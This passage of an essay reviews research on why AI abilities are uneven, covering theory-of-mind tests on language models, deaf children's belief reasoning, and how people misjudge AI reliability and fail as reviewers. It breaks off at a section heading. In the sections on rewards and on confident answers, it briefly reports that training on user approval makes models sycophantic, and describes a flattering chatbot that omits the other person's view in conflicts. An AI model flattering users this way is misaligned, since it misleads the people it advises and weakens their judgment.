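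Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that evolution can't have written each skill into the genome, because the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections would take about 100 terabytes to store and the human genome holds a few hundred megabytes. Evolution must instead have improved the brain's design and way of learning. Erdil estimates that the best AI systems already use at least as much computation as a brain and far more data, so where people still do better, the brain must have better algorithms. These should exist mainly for skills that are evolutionarily old and mattered a great deal for survival and reproduction.

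Skills like seeing look easy because almost everyone has them. A gifted mathematician may be ten times as productive as a typical one, but nobody sees ten times as well as a typical person. Erdil predicts that AI will master a skill sooner if the best people are much better at it than the typical person after the same amount of training.

The argument also applies to social abilities. Nearly everyone can tell where another person is looking, but explaining what Anne thinks Sally believes requires language, which is recent in evolutionary terms. Models do better at the second task, as the argument implies.

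Nobody has tested the paradox, however, according to AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. A fair test would need a representative sample of tasks. Many tasks, such as playing tic-tac-toe, are easy for both people and computers, and many, such as predicting hit songs, are hard for both. AI researchers rarely discuss either kind and concentrate on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other. This makes it seem that whatever is hard for people is easy for computers, and vice versa. According to the essay, abstract reasoning also may not be a separate skill, since early reasoning programs worked only in closed settings with fixed rules. Recognizing objects was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning made rapid progress on it around 2012.

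Social abilities pose a more specific problem for Moravec's paradox. Infants show signs of reading goals in their first year, so this ability is not a recent product of adult reasoning, yet models do well at recognizing intentions in pictures. The age of a skill can't explain why models succeed at this and fail at understanding viewpoints. Their general knowledge of everyday scenes may explain it. Moravec's paradox explains people's surprise at a model's failures quite well, and better than it explains the failures themselves.

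### What text contains and what it leaves out

Novels, advice columns and court reports are full of statements about what people wanted, believed and wrongly assumed. Writers rarely mention that someone who walks into a room can see a flower on top of a suitcase, because readers take it for granted. A model that learns from text should therefore become good at talking about beliefs before it can reliably work out what a person can see.

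To find out how far language alone can take a learner, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, gave GPT-3 and a group of people 192 new short passages. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and Anna moves it to a basket. Sean watches her in half of the versions and is out of the room in the other half. The passage ends with an incomplete sentence, such as "Sean thinks the book is in the". The researchers compared the probabilities $p$ that GPT-3 gave to the two places:

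$$\text{log-odds} = \log p(\text{box}) - \log p(\text{basket})$$

A positive number means the model gives "box" the higher probability, which is right only if Sean missed the move. GPT-3, which was trained on more language than anyone encounters in a lifetime, was right 74.5 percent of the time, and people were right 82.7 percent of the time. Trott and colleagues concluded that exposure to language can explain part of the human ability to reason about beliefs, but that people must also rely on something else.

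The gap between people and GPT-3 is less certain than it looks. The human figure covers only 613 of 1,156 participants, because the researchers excluded anyone who failed questions about where the book had been. When they excluded only answers that named neither place, people's accuracy was 73.1 percent, slightly below GPT-3's. Many of the excluded participants were probably not paying attention, so the original, higher human figure is the better estimate of what people can do.

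*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by some of the same researchers, tested 41 models with public weights on these passages. Fourteen responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The average accuracy was 56.4 percent, where guessing would give 50, and the best models only equaled GPT-3. Size was the only property that clearly mattered, with accuracy about 8 percentage points higher for a model with ten times as many parameters. The amount of training text and later training to follow instructions made no clear difference.

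Both people and models were also more likely to expect John to be mistaken after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the". Writers often use "thinks" when someone is wrong, so a learner could pick up this expectation from text. The effect in people was within the range the models showed, so word patterns could explain the human bias about "thinks". But whether John had seen the book being moved affected people more than it affected any of the 41 models, so word patterns didn't give these models human-level sensitivity to what he had seen.

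These models are small by current standards, and GPT-4 already answered standard false-belief questions almost perfectly. But OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on human feedback, and it may have seen similar stories, so neither the smaller models' shortfall nor GPT-4's success shows whether text alone is enough.

### Children who get language late

More than 90 percent of deaf children have hearing parents, few of whom become fluent in a sign language, so many of these children get little conversation in their early years. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* (Meristo and Surian, 2025) reviews how this affects their understanding of other minds.

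In one study by Candida Peterson and Michael Siegal, 34 deaf children who had learned to sign late passed an average of 1.44 of three false-belief tasks at age nine. Eleven deaf children who had grown up with a signing relative averaged 2.73, and hearing children of four and a half averaged 2.52. The deaf groups did not differ reliably in nonverbal intelligence or in their teachers' ratings of their language. A lack of early conversation therefore seems a likelier cause of the delay than deafness itself.

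The children who signed late may have struggled for reasons beyond not understanding the questions. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes two studies of language-delayed deaf children in which vocabulary and grammar predicted success even on tasks that used as few words as possible. *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure to sign language* is a brain-imaging study that included 12 deaf children who first encountered American Sign Language up to seven years late. When they followed stories about people's thoughts, a brain region involved in understanding minds responded much as it does in younger children with a similar amount of language experience.

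Training can also help. In a six-week program that used drawings of thought bubbles, deaf children's average false-belief score rose from 1.15 to 2.08 out of 3, while comparison groups hardly improved.

Researchers still disagree about how conversation helps children understand beliefs. Meristo and Surian discuss whether it helps them interpret the experimenter's question, activates an innate ability, gives them practice in remembering what people think, or supplies the concept of belief itself. Brain differences might also contribute to delays. One study of children born blind found delays in those whose blindness had a neural cause but not in those whose blindness came from the eyeball, though both groups had missed the same visual experience. Only some of these accounts imply that a model could get the concept of belief from language.

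A group of deaf adults in Nicaragua is the closest thing to a mirror image of a language model. These "homesigners" had never learned a spoken or signed language and communicated with their hearing families through gestures they had invented. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) tested them and compared them with the first users of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which emerged among deaf schoolchildren around 1980, and with hearing Spanish speakers who had little or no schooling.

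The false-belief tasks needed almost no language. In one, participants chose the best of three plates of cookies and discovered that the four cookies on the fullest plate were ceramic. They then won money for correctly predicting which plate a newcomer would choose. In the other, they discovered that a matchbox contained a key and predicted whether a newcomer would pair the matchbox with something to light or with a lock.

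| Group | What does the other person see? | Predicted the newcomer's mistake about the cookies | Predicted the newcomer's mistake about the matchbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| First signers of Nicaraguan Sign Language | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners also understood how an object looks from another side, and that a photograph still shows the original object after someone has replaced that object with another. They had watched people for decades and knew what others could see, but they did not predict false beliefs. Language models have the opposite experience and roughly the opposite pattern of abilities.

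Four people are a very small sample, and half of the Spanish speakers also failed the easier task. If each homesigner had a 50% chance of passing it, all four would fail one time in 16. The larger studies of deaf children make the result more believable, though not conclusive.

In the task with a partition between two people, most models could often say which blocks the other person saw and then chose a block that person couldn't see. This is the strongest evidence against a purely text-based explanation, because the models had the relevant fact, so missing data can't be the whole reason for their mistake.

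### Thinking that leaves no trace

Even a complete record of what people write and do would leave out how they decided to do it. It would include a reply such as "Don't worry about it", but not the writer's guess about why a friend went quiet. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that AI lacks this hidden part of thinking. They define "cognitive dark matter" as mental functions that shape behavior but are hard to infer from it. Their list includes monitoring one's own thinking, changing strategy, learning throughout life, finding new explanations, social reasoning and emotional intelligence.

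One piece of evidence is what developers measure. Mineault and colleagues examined 37 benchmarks from the launch documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Almost all of them tested abilities such as planning and logical reasoning. The two clear exceptions were a set of puzzles with unfamiliar rules and a test of customer support, which requires social reasoning. Large brain-imaging datasets have a similar bias toward vision and language, which AI already handles well. (GPT-5.2 classified the benchmarks, so the exact division depends partly on a model's judgment.)

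A second piece of evidence concerns long tasks. If a system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake at every moment, its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the rate of such mistakes. The ratio between the task length at which it succeeds 80 percent of the time and the length at which it succeeds half of the time is then fixed:

$$\frac{t_{80}}{t_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

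For leading models since GPT-4, tasks completed 80 percent of the time are about 0.2 times as long as tasks completed half of the time. For people, the ratio is about 0.04. Suppose a current model and a person both complete 80 percent of one-hour tasks. The model would then complete half of the tasks that take about 5 hours, and the person half of those that take about 25 hours. For a system with the same success rate on one-hour tasks but a constant risk of failure over time, the figure would be about 3 hours. From GPT-4 to Anthropic's Mythos, the length of task that models complete half of the time grew from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio barely changed.

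Mineault and colleagues suggest that people do better on long tasks because they notice when something is going wrong and change their approach. This is plausible, but the numbers don't establish it. The human data probably combine people of different skill levels, and such a mixture lowers the ratio even if nobody corrects any mistakes. The figures also come from technical tasks, not social ones.

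They propose training models on the process of thinking as well as its results. The training data would come from computer models of human decisions, eye tracking, people thinking aloud, and brain recordings made while people solve problems. The first milestone would be about 500 hours of data. If they are right, this should improve social reasoning more than the same amount of ordinary behavioral data would.

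Mineault and colleagues list emotional intelligence among the functions AI is missing, but models outscore most people on multiple-choice tests of it. A lack of benchmarks for an ability also doesn't show that models are weak at it, only that developers don't report it. Mineault and colleagues accept that ordinary AI research may even out these abilities before neuroscience has much effect.

### Learning by exploring

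Children seek out information rather than waiting to be given a dataset. The psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that they learn by exploring and from the people who look after them. A baby who drops a spoon, watches a parent pick it up and drops it again is testing what both the spoon and the parent will do. The parent makes this possible by keeping the baby safe and responding.

*What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) includes the folk tale of stone soup as one of three stories about intelligence. In the tale, travelers promise to make soup from a stone, and the villagers supply all the real ingredients. Language models are similar in that people supply the text they learn from and the feedback that improves them.

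This explanation fits the order in which children learn. Infants can explore what people reach for and look at long before anyone can explain a mistaken belief to them. The Velcro mittens experiment also supports the explanation, because practice helped infants understand another person's reach and watching did not.

But practice isn't always necessary, and the Nicaraguan homesigners suggest that it isn't always enough. They had families, friends and a lifetime of acting among other people, but still did not predict false beliefs. Children may gain their early abilities through exploration and much of what comes later through conversation. A language model, by contrast, starts with a written record of conversation.

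AI systems can explore too. A model that plays millions of games or tries millions of programs discovers things nobody showed it. But developers usually choose the goal of this exploration in advance, and the goal is rarely to learn about people.

### Rewards that a computer can check

A model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times while a computer marks every answer, which makes training with verifiable rewards fast and cheap. No program can check whether an apology made a customer feel better. AI as Normal Technology suggests that a lack of automatic checks may be one of the limits on AI reasoning, and gives law as an example. An AI system can write millions of legal arguments, but unlike in chess, it gets no immediate and accurate feedback on which ones are good.

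The one plentiful signal developers have about social behavior is whether users like a reply. But people often like flattery, so training on this signal can make a model more sycophantic instead of wiser.

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, turn the general idea into a mathematical theory. Training can make only a limited number of changes to a model, and most of them improve whatever the main objective rewards. For a neglected ability, the improvement $\Delta C$ in one training step is at most about

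$$\Delta C \lesssim \eta\,(\delta + \varepsilon M)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\delta$ is how much the main objective happens to help the ability. $M$ is how much a suitable second objective would help, and $\varepsilon$ is the weight developers give that second objective. If $\delta$ is 0.02, $M$ is 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the limit is 0.03$\eta$. Increasing $\varepsilon$ to 0.2 raises the limit to 0.22$\eta$, about seven times as much.

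The theory is clear but untested. It assumes that an ability improves roughly in proportion to its share of the training effort, which is close to the conclusion it is meant to prove. Shu and Wei do allow for abilities that reinforce each other, so training in one area doesn't have to hold back all the others.

Verifiable rewards probably make the profile more uneven, but they can't have caused the unevenness originally, because GPT-4 was good at hints and irony and bad at slightly altered false-belief stories before reasoning models existed. Models also still make mistakes about whether someone can see a block behind a partition, even though a computer could generate and mark millions of such scenes. Developers may not have considered these questions worth training on, in which case the cause is what companies choose to reward rather than what a computer can check.

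### Steps that a model learns only in part

In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) built a small language model whose strange failures are easy to trace. It plays the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia wrote a million solutions as strings of symbols and trained the model to continue them. The model solved 99.9 percent of randomly scrambled boards, none of which had been in its training data.

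The model failed when Bhatia gave it a board that was one move from the solution. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 percent. It failed because only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so its training data included practically no easy boards. It had learned to continue the kind of solution in that data without learning what the solution was for.

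A controlled experiment suggests that more varied examples aren't always enough to fix the problem. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained small networks on a game with two steps. In each round, the network is given a board with four weights placed in five slots. The lower step is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper step uses only the total in the first slot. A high total switches a hidden mode on, a low total switches it off, and a middling total leaves it unchanged. The mode determines how likely a high or low total is in the next round, and the network has to predict those probabilities.

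Tsiokos trained networks on the prediction alone and then checked what they had learned about the totals. A simple program could read the first slot's total from a network's internal activity for 97 to 98 percent of boards. For the other four slots, which don't affect the prediction, the figure fell during training from between 24 and 37 percent to between 5 and 10 percent. The networks had learned the lower step only where the upper step depended on it.

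The networks' predictions were almost perfect on ordinary sequences. But on sequences specially constructed so that several middling boards followed a high or low one, the largest error was about 0.25. That is the distance between the right predictions for "on" and "off", so in the worst cases a network predicted as if the mode were the opposite of what it was, which an average score would not have revealed.

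Other experiments varied how information about the totals reached the prediction. The table shows how many of 24,435 boards each network put in the wrong category (high, middling or low) in three training runs.

| Information available to the prediction | Boards misread in each run |
|---|---|
| The network also learns to report the totals, but its report doesn't feed into the prediction | 331, 725, 637 |
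| The network's own report feeds into the prediction | 117, 43, 39 |
| Exact totals, written as numbers | 317, 121, 10 |
| Exact totals, with a separate input for each possible value | 0, 0, 2 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the report reaches the prediction, and the last two differ only in how the experiment encodes the totals. Each pair used the same training examples, so gaps in the examples can't explain the differences in results. A network can compute a useful fact without using it, or receive it in a form that is hard to use.

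A network can also lose a fact it has learned. Tsiokos took networks that calculated the totals perfectly on 1,555 test sequences and trained them further on the prediction alone. After one training step under the standard settings, they still got only 393, 5 and 518 sequences right. Gentler settings did far less damage, and blocking the prediction's influence on this part of the network prevented the damage.

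The networks had about 40,000 parameters, and each condition had only three runs. Some failed even with exact totals, and Tsiokos couldn't identify why. It is therefore uncertain whether large language models behave the same way.

Still, knowing what someone can see is a step toward predicting what they will do, just as the totals are a step toward predicting the next board. In the task with the partition, models chose the right block far more often when they first had to state what the other person could see. Feeding the networks' own totals into their predictions had a similar effect. Of all the explanations, this one best fits the gap between stating a belief and acting on it.

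### The human yardstick

The order in which AI abilities arrive seems strange partly because we compare AI with people. A chess program or a calculator doesn't seem uneven until someone lists what people can do that it can't. The order of difficulty also depends on how researchers test each ability. They measure where infants look but ask models questions, and a model might do badly on a looking test that infants pass.

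The jaggedness index makes this dependence explicit, because it divides a model's distance from the human average by the spread among people. Suppose people average 95 percent at judging where someone is looking, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A model that scores 86 percent has a z-score of −3. If people average 60 percent on a test of tact, with a standard deviation of 20 points, a model that scores 51 percent is also 9 points behind, but its z-score is only −0.45. A model's largest weaknesses will therefore appear in skills that nearly everyone has. Moravec's paradox is about these same skills, so the index can exaggerate the pattern that the paradox predicts.

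Measurement can't fully explain the different order. GPT-5.2 was 30 percentage points less accurate than people at judging which of two objects a man in a photo was looking at, and that gap is in raw accuracy, before any division by a standard deviation.

### What should smooth the profile?

The explanations differ on which changes to training would help. Larger models trained on more text should improve at what text describes. The results so far fit this, since larger models did better on Sean's book but not in the experiments on viewpoints in pictures. Shu and Wei likewise predict that scale alone will improve most abilities but leave them uneven.

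Video shows what text leaves out, such as where people look just before they reach for something. If missing data is the main problem, video should help models understand viewpoints. It may not help automatically, because a model can predict most of a video without working out what anyone in it sees. A good test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on videos of people and the other on the same amount of video without people, and then ask both about viewpoints in written stories. If the first model did better, that would show it had learned something about what people can see and hadn't only become better at reading images.

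Giving an AI system a body would test Gopnik's idea, but a robot that does well may simply have collected better data. Researchers could check this by training a second system on recordings of everything the robot saw and did. If the second system learned just as much, the data would explain the robot's success, rather than the act of exploring. The mitten experiment similarly compared practice with watching.

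New rewards are probably the easiest change to test. A developer could generate rooms in which a computer tracks exactly who can see what, and reward a model for correct answers. If the model then also handed people the right block, a lack of suitable rewards would plausibly explain the original failure. If it only got better at saying what people can see, the problem would lie in connecting that knowledge to its actions. Rewarding answers alone may not help with that. In Tsiokos's results, networks that also learned to report the totals misread more boards than networks trained only on the prediction, when the report didn't feed into the prediction. Rewarding both the right action and the right answer would better test whether a model can learn the connection.

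## Why do people misjudge where an AI is reliable, and does human review help?

People who see an AI system solve a hard problem tend to assume it can also solve easier ones. This is a good way to judge a person, but it leads people to trust AI with tasks it does badly and sometimes to reject it for tasks it does well. Human review doesn't reliably correct this mistake. In experiments, people with AI help do better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Together they are most likely to outperform both when the person is better than the AI. Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong, which often doesn't happen with social judgments.

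### Judging AI by human difficulty

School tests depend on the idea that difficulty is roughly the same for everyone. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) describes this reasoning as an "ability model", in which a person's chance of success rises with their ability and falls with the task's difficulty. Failing an easy task is therefore strong evidence of low ability, and solving a hard one is strong evidence of high ability.

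Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that people apply this model to AI while ranking tasks by how hard they are for humans. They write the difficulty $\tilde{\delta}$ that a person attributes to a task for an AI as

$$\tilde{\delta} = w\,\delta_{\text{human}} + (1-w)\,\delta_{\text{AI}}$$

where $w$ runs from 0 to 1. At $w = 1$, the person assumes that AI finds hard exactly what people find hard.

They tested this with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. In August 2023, ChatGPT answered 82 percent correctly and adults 67 percent. ChatGPT did about as well on questions that people found hard as on those they found easy. To see what people expected, 911 participants earned money for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's answers, while 222 others predicted a randomly chosen person's. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a question,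 participants rated a person's chance of success 6.5 points lower and ChatGPT's 3.2 points lower. The right adjustment for ChatGPT was about zero. Participants also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy question than after it failed a hard one.

Experience only partly corrected this. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a task to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. People solved 78 percent of the easy tasks and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. At the end, participants chose who would do ten tasks of each kind. Using people for the easy tasks and AI for the hard ones would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for AI alone and 10.1 for people alone. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 percent of participants chose it for everything,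 compared with 15 percent when the researchers presented it as a "black box". Each version had fewer than 60 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a humanlike design seems to encourage people to expect humanlike strengths and weaknesses.

The same habit can make people give up on a useful system. Dreyfuss and Raux studied a parenting-advice chatbot that gave mostly highly useful answers. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. These answers were all equally useless, but some misunderstood the question in a way a person might. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install it is an understandable mistake, while one about baby food seems absurd. After the understandable mistakes, 49 percent of parents wanted a link to the chatbot, compared with 39 percent after the absurd ones.

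Not every experiment finds such a reaction. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on tasks where success earned 50 cents. Average bids fell from 27 to 21 cents as the number of errors rose from one to five. But bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a pattern of errors unlike a human's if they can see it clearly. The pattern was visible here in ten diagrams sorted by complexity, but conversations with customers can't be sorted that easily.

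### Generalizing from one answer to the next

Since nobody can test a general-purpose system on everything, people have to guess from a few answers how it will do elsewhere. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples of such guesses, using questions from 79 kinds of task. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate.

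For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. When they did, a small language model could learn to predict the changes. It predicted that people would change their minds 46 percent of the time after a wrong answer and 32 percent of the time after a right one.

These guesses matter because they determine what people use a system for. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that never make mistakes in arithmetic. The first can do nothing else, and its user soon notices and gives it only arithmetic. The second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who sees it solve the advanced problems may trust it with all three kinds of math. If questions of the three kinds are equally common, the second model is right only two-thirds of the time, while the first is right every time it is used, even though it can do less.

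One real example involves moral judgment. Llama-2 70B correctly answered a question about what the philosopher David Hume thought morality is based on. People who saw this became more confident that it would correctly answer a second question, which it got wrong. The second question was which of two characters had done something clearly wrong, one who stabs somebody or one who takes away his son's games for skipping school.

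Vafa and colleagues also compared people's likely expectations with the answers of eight models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched expectations best. When wrong answers counted so heavily that a user should be 99 percent sure before relying on the model, GPT-4 came last, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for the much weaker Alpaca 7B. That difference is tiny, and the expectations came from the small language model's predictions of how people react to a single answer. So the result shows only that a more capable model isn't necessarily easier to predict, not that GPT-4 was the riskier choice.

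Other studies have had similar results. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), people expected an AI's different abilities to be closely correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. On average, their predictions were much closer to other people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

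### A model of local reliability

Even someone without these habits would have trouble judging where an AI is reliable, because the quality figures users see are averages. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows mathematically why an average can mislead.

Gans places all possible tasks on a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer changes along the line as a random walk, so neighboring tasks usually have similar answers, and the answers can differ more the further apart the tasks are. The system knows the correct answer only at certain points, scattered at random. For any other task, it makes the best possible guess by drawing a straight line between the nearest known answers. If these lie at $a$ and $b$, the expected squared error at task $x$ is

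$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

The error is zero at the known points and greatest halfway between them. Its average over a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length. The system's guesses look the same everywhere, so the user can't tell whether a task is beside a known point or in the middle of a wide gap.

Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. If the spans between pylons alternate between 2 and 8 meters, the average span is 5 meters. But someone crossing the bridge covers 80 percent of the distance on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters over the crossing. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the known points are scattered at random, a user's task falls into a gap that is, on average, twice as long as the average gap.

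In the model, using the system is worth $1 - \sigma^2(x)/q$, where $q$ is the amount of error the user can tolerate, and doing without it is worth 0. If $q = 1$, the bridge gives these results:

| What the user knows | Share of tasks given to the system | Average benefit per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about individual tasks, and uses it for all of them | 100% | −0.13 |
| Which gaps are short, and uses it only there | 20% | 0.13 |
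| The expected error on every task | 43% | 0.24 |

A buyer who looked only at the average span of 5 meters would expect a benefit of 0.17 from using the system for everything, but would lose by doing so. Someone who knows where the system is weak can still benefit from it. The best-informed user also gives it tasks in the long gaps if they are within about 1.2 meters of a known point.

Doubling the number of known points shortens the gaps between them to 1 and 4 meters, and using the system for everything then brings a benefit of 0.43, but 80 percent of tasks still fall into the longer gaps. For a second user who can tolerate only half as much error, the improved system is exactly as useful as the old one was for the first user. This may be why surprising failures persist in high-stakes work while benchmark scores rise.

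Users have to learn where an AI is unreliable, either from experience or from signals such as its stated confidence. Gans shows that learning from experience is slow when reliability changes abruptly or when tasks differ in many ways, as conversations with people do.

Gans doesn't test this theoretical model on a real system. In it, every error comes from a gap in knowledge. That could explain why an AI model trained on many Sally-Anne stories gets the one about the flower on the suitcase wrong, but not why AI models correctly said which blocks a person could see and then picked one that was hidden from them. The inspection paradox also depends on how the test cases are chosen. A random sample of a company's own cases gives the right average, but that average doesn't show which cases are risky.

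### Long and confident answers

Users who can't see how reliable an AI is on a particular task may judge it by how its answer sounds. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They asked 301 people to read answers from three language models and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct.

The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer than for a wrong one 75 to 78 percent of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer higher only 59 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' reliability that was missing from their explanations.

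Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so people would probably overestimate accuracy less on ordinary questions.

People did respond sensibly to phrases such as "I am not sure". To estimate the effect of wording that always matched the model's internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the cases in which it did. In those cases, people estimated more accurately how likely the model was to be right, but their own answers didn't improve. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, so knowing that the model might be wrong helped them little.

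Cheng and colleagues found that agreement also raises trust in conversations about personal conflicts. People rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies as better and were more willing to return to it. Its replies were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. When a reply leaves these out, nothing in it reminds the user that they are missing.

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists, too, trusted an AI's recommendations about patients more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgment. Reviewers who do this will miss cases where they and the AI are both wrong, though it can be reasonable to trust an adviser who agrees with you.

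### Do people and AI do better together?

The obvious safeguard is to let a person make the final decision. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each difference as Hedges' $g$, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive value means people and AI together did better.

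| People with AI, compared with | Average difference ($g$) |
|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone, choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone, creating something | 0.19 (could be chance) |
| The better of the two alone, where people were better | 0.46 |
| The better of the two alone, where AI was better | −0.54 |

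For example, in one of these studies, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In the same study, people identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time, the AI again 73 percent, and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI.

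This is somewhat encouraging for judgments that people still make better than AI, such as where a customer is looking. It is less encouraging where the AI is usually better, because the reviewer will often overrule it wrongly. A deployer frequently doesn't know which is better at a given social judgment, and can only find out by measuring both separately.

Most of those experiments involved older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since covered generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure uses only the 171 results that also measured the AI alone. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways, so dividing the work may not have caused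 the improvement. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes measuring it by counting how often someone drops a correct judgment because the system gave wrong advice. In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions for labeling data. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and those who viewed AI more favorably also corrected fewer.

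The opposite error, rejecting good advice, gets less attention but can be more common. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin diseases, then saw an AI assistant's answers with sources and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But the published counts imply that the assistant alone was right in 87.5 percent of the 736 decisions, so the physicians would have done better on average by always copying it.

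In 171 decisions, the physician was wrong at first and the assistant was right. The physician adopted the right answer in 110 of these and missed it in 61. In another 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and the assistant was wrong, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17 of them. Rejecting good advice therefore led to more wrong answers than accepting bad advice did, although in a hospital one kind of mistake might do far more harm than the other.

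*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which experts tended to rely on AI too little and novices too much. Experienced radiologists, for instance, were more likely than novices to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis. Assigning the most senior person to review an AI's output may therefore replace too much reliance with too little.

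Human review can fail to correct a biased AI, as an experiment on hiring shows. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with simulated AI systems that favored applicants of certain races. Participants followed the biased recommendations up to 90 percent of the time, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Writing for Brookings, the researchers conclude that people can't adequately detect and correct such biases, so simply requiring a human in the loop doesn't solve the problem. The AI systems were simulated and no real jobs were at stake, so recruiters who have to answer for their choices might be more careful.

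### Explanations, sources and stated doubts

An explanation is meant to help a reviewer spot mistakes, but it can also make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch. A reviewer can quickly check an explanation that identifies which message a customer received on Tuesday, but would have to read the whole conversation to check a claim that the customer "seems frustrated."

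The two meta-analyses also give mixed results on explanations. In the 2024 analysis, explanations made no significant difference. In the 2026 one, people gained more from AI that explained its answers, but that could be simply because the AI was usually right and explanations made people follow it more often. In a study that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes, systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

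Sources also help in some cases and do harm in others. When Chanda and colleagues' assistant was right and the physician wrong, physicians adopted its answer 77 percent of the time if they thought a source supported it and 34 percent if they didn't. When the assistant was wrong and the physician right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the assistant, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The physicians judged whether the sources supported the assistant, so some may have seen support because they already found the answer convincing. By contrast, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when the answers listed sources. Sources probably help when they lead people to check the answer, and do harm when people accept an apparent match without checking.

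Research cited in *Is That Clear?* (2026) found that first-person statements of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", also make people rely less on an AI's answers. This is useful only if the AI expresses uncertainty when it is likely to be wrong. An AI that misreads a customer's sarcasm without detecting the error will not express any doubt about its interpretation.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

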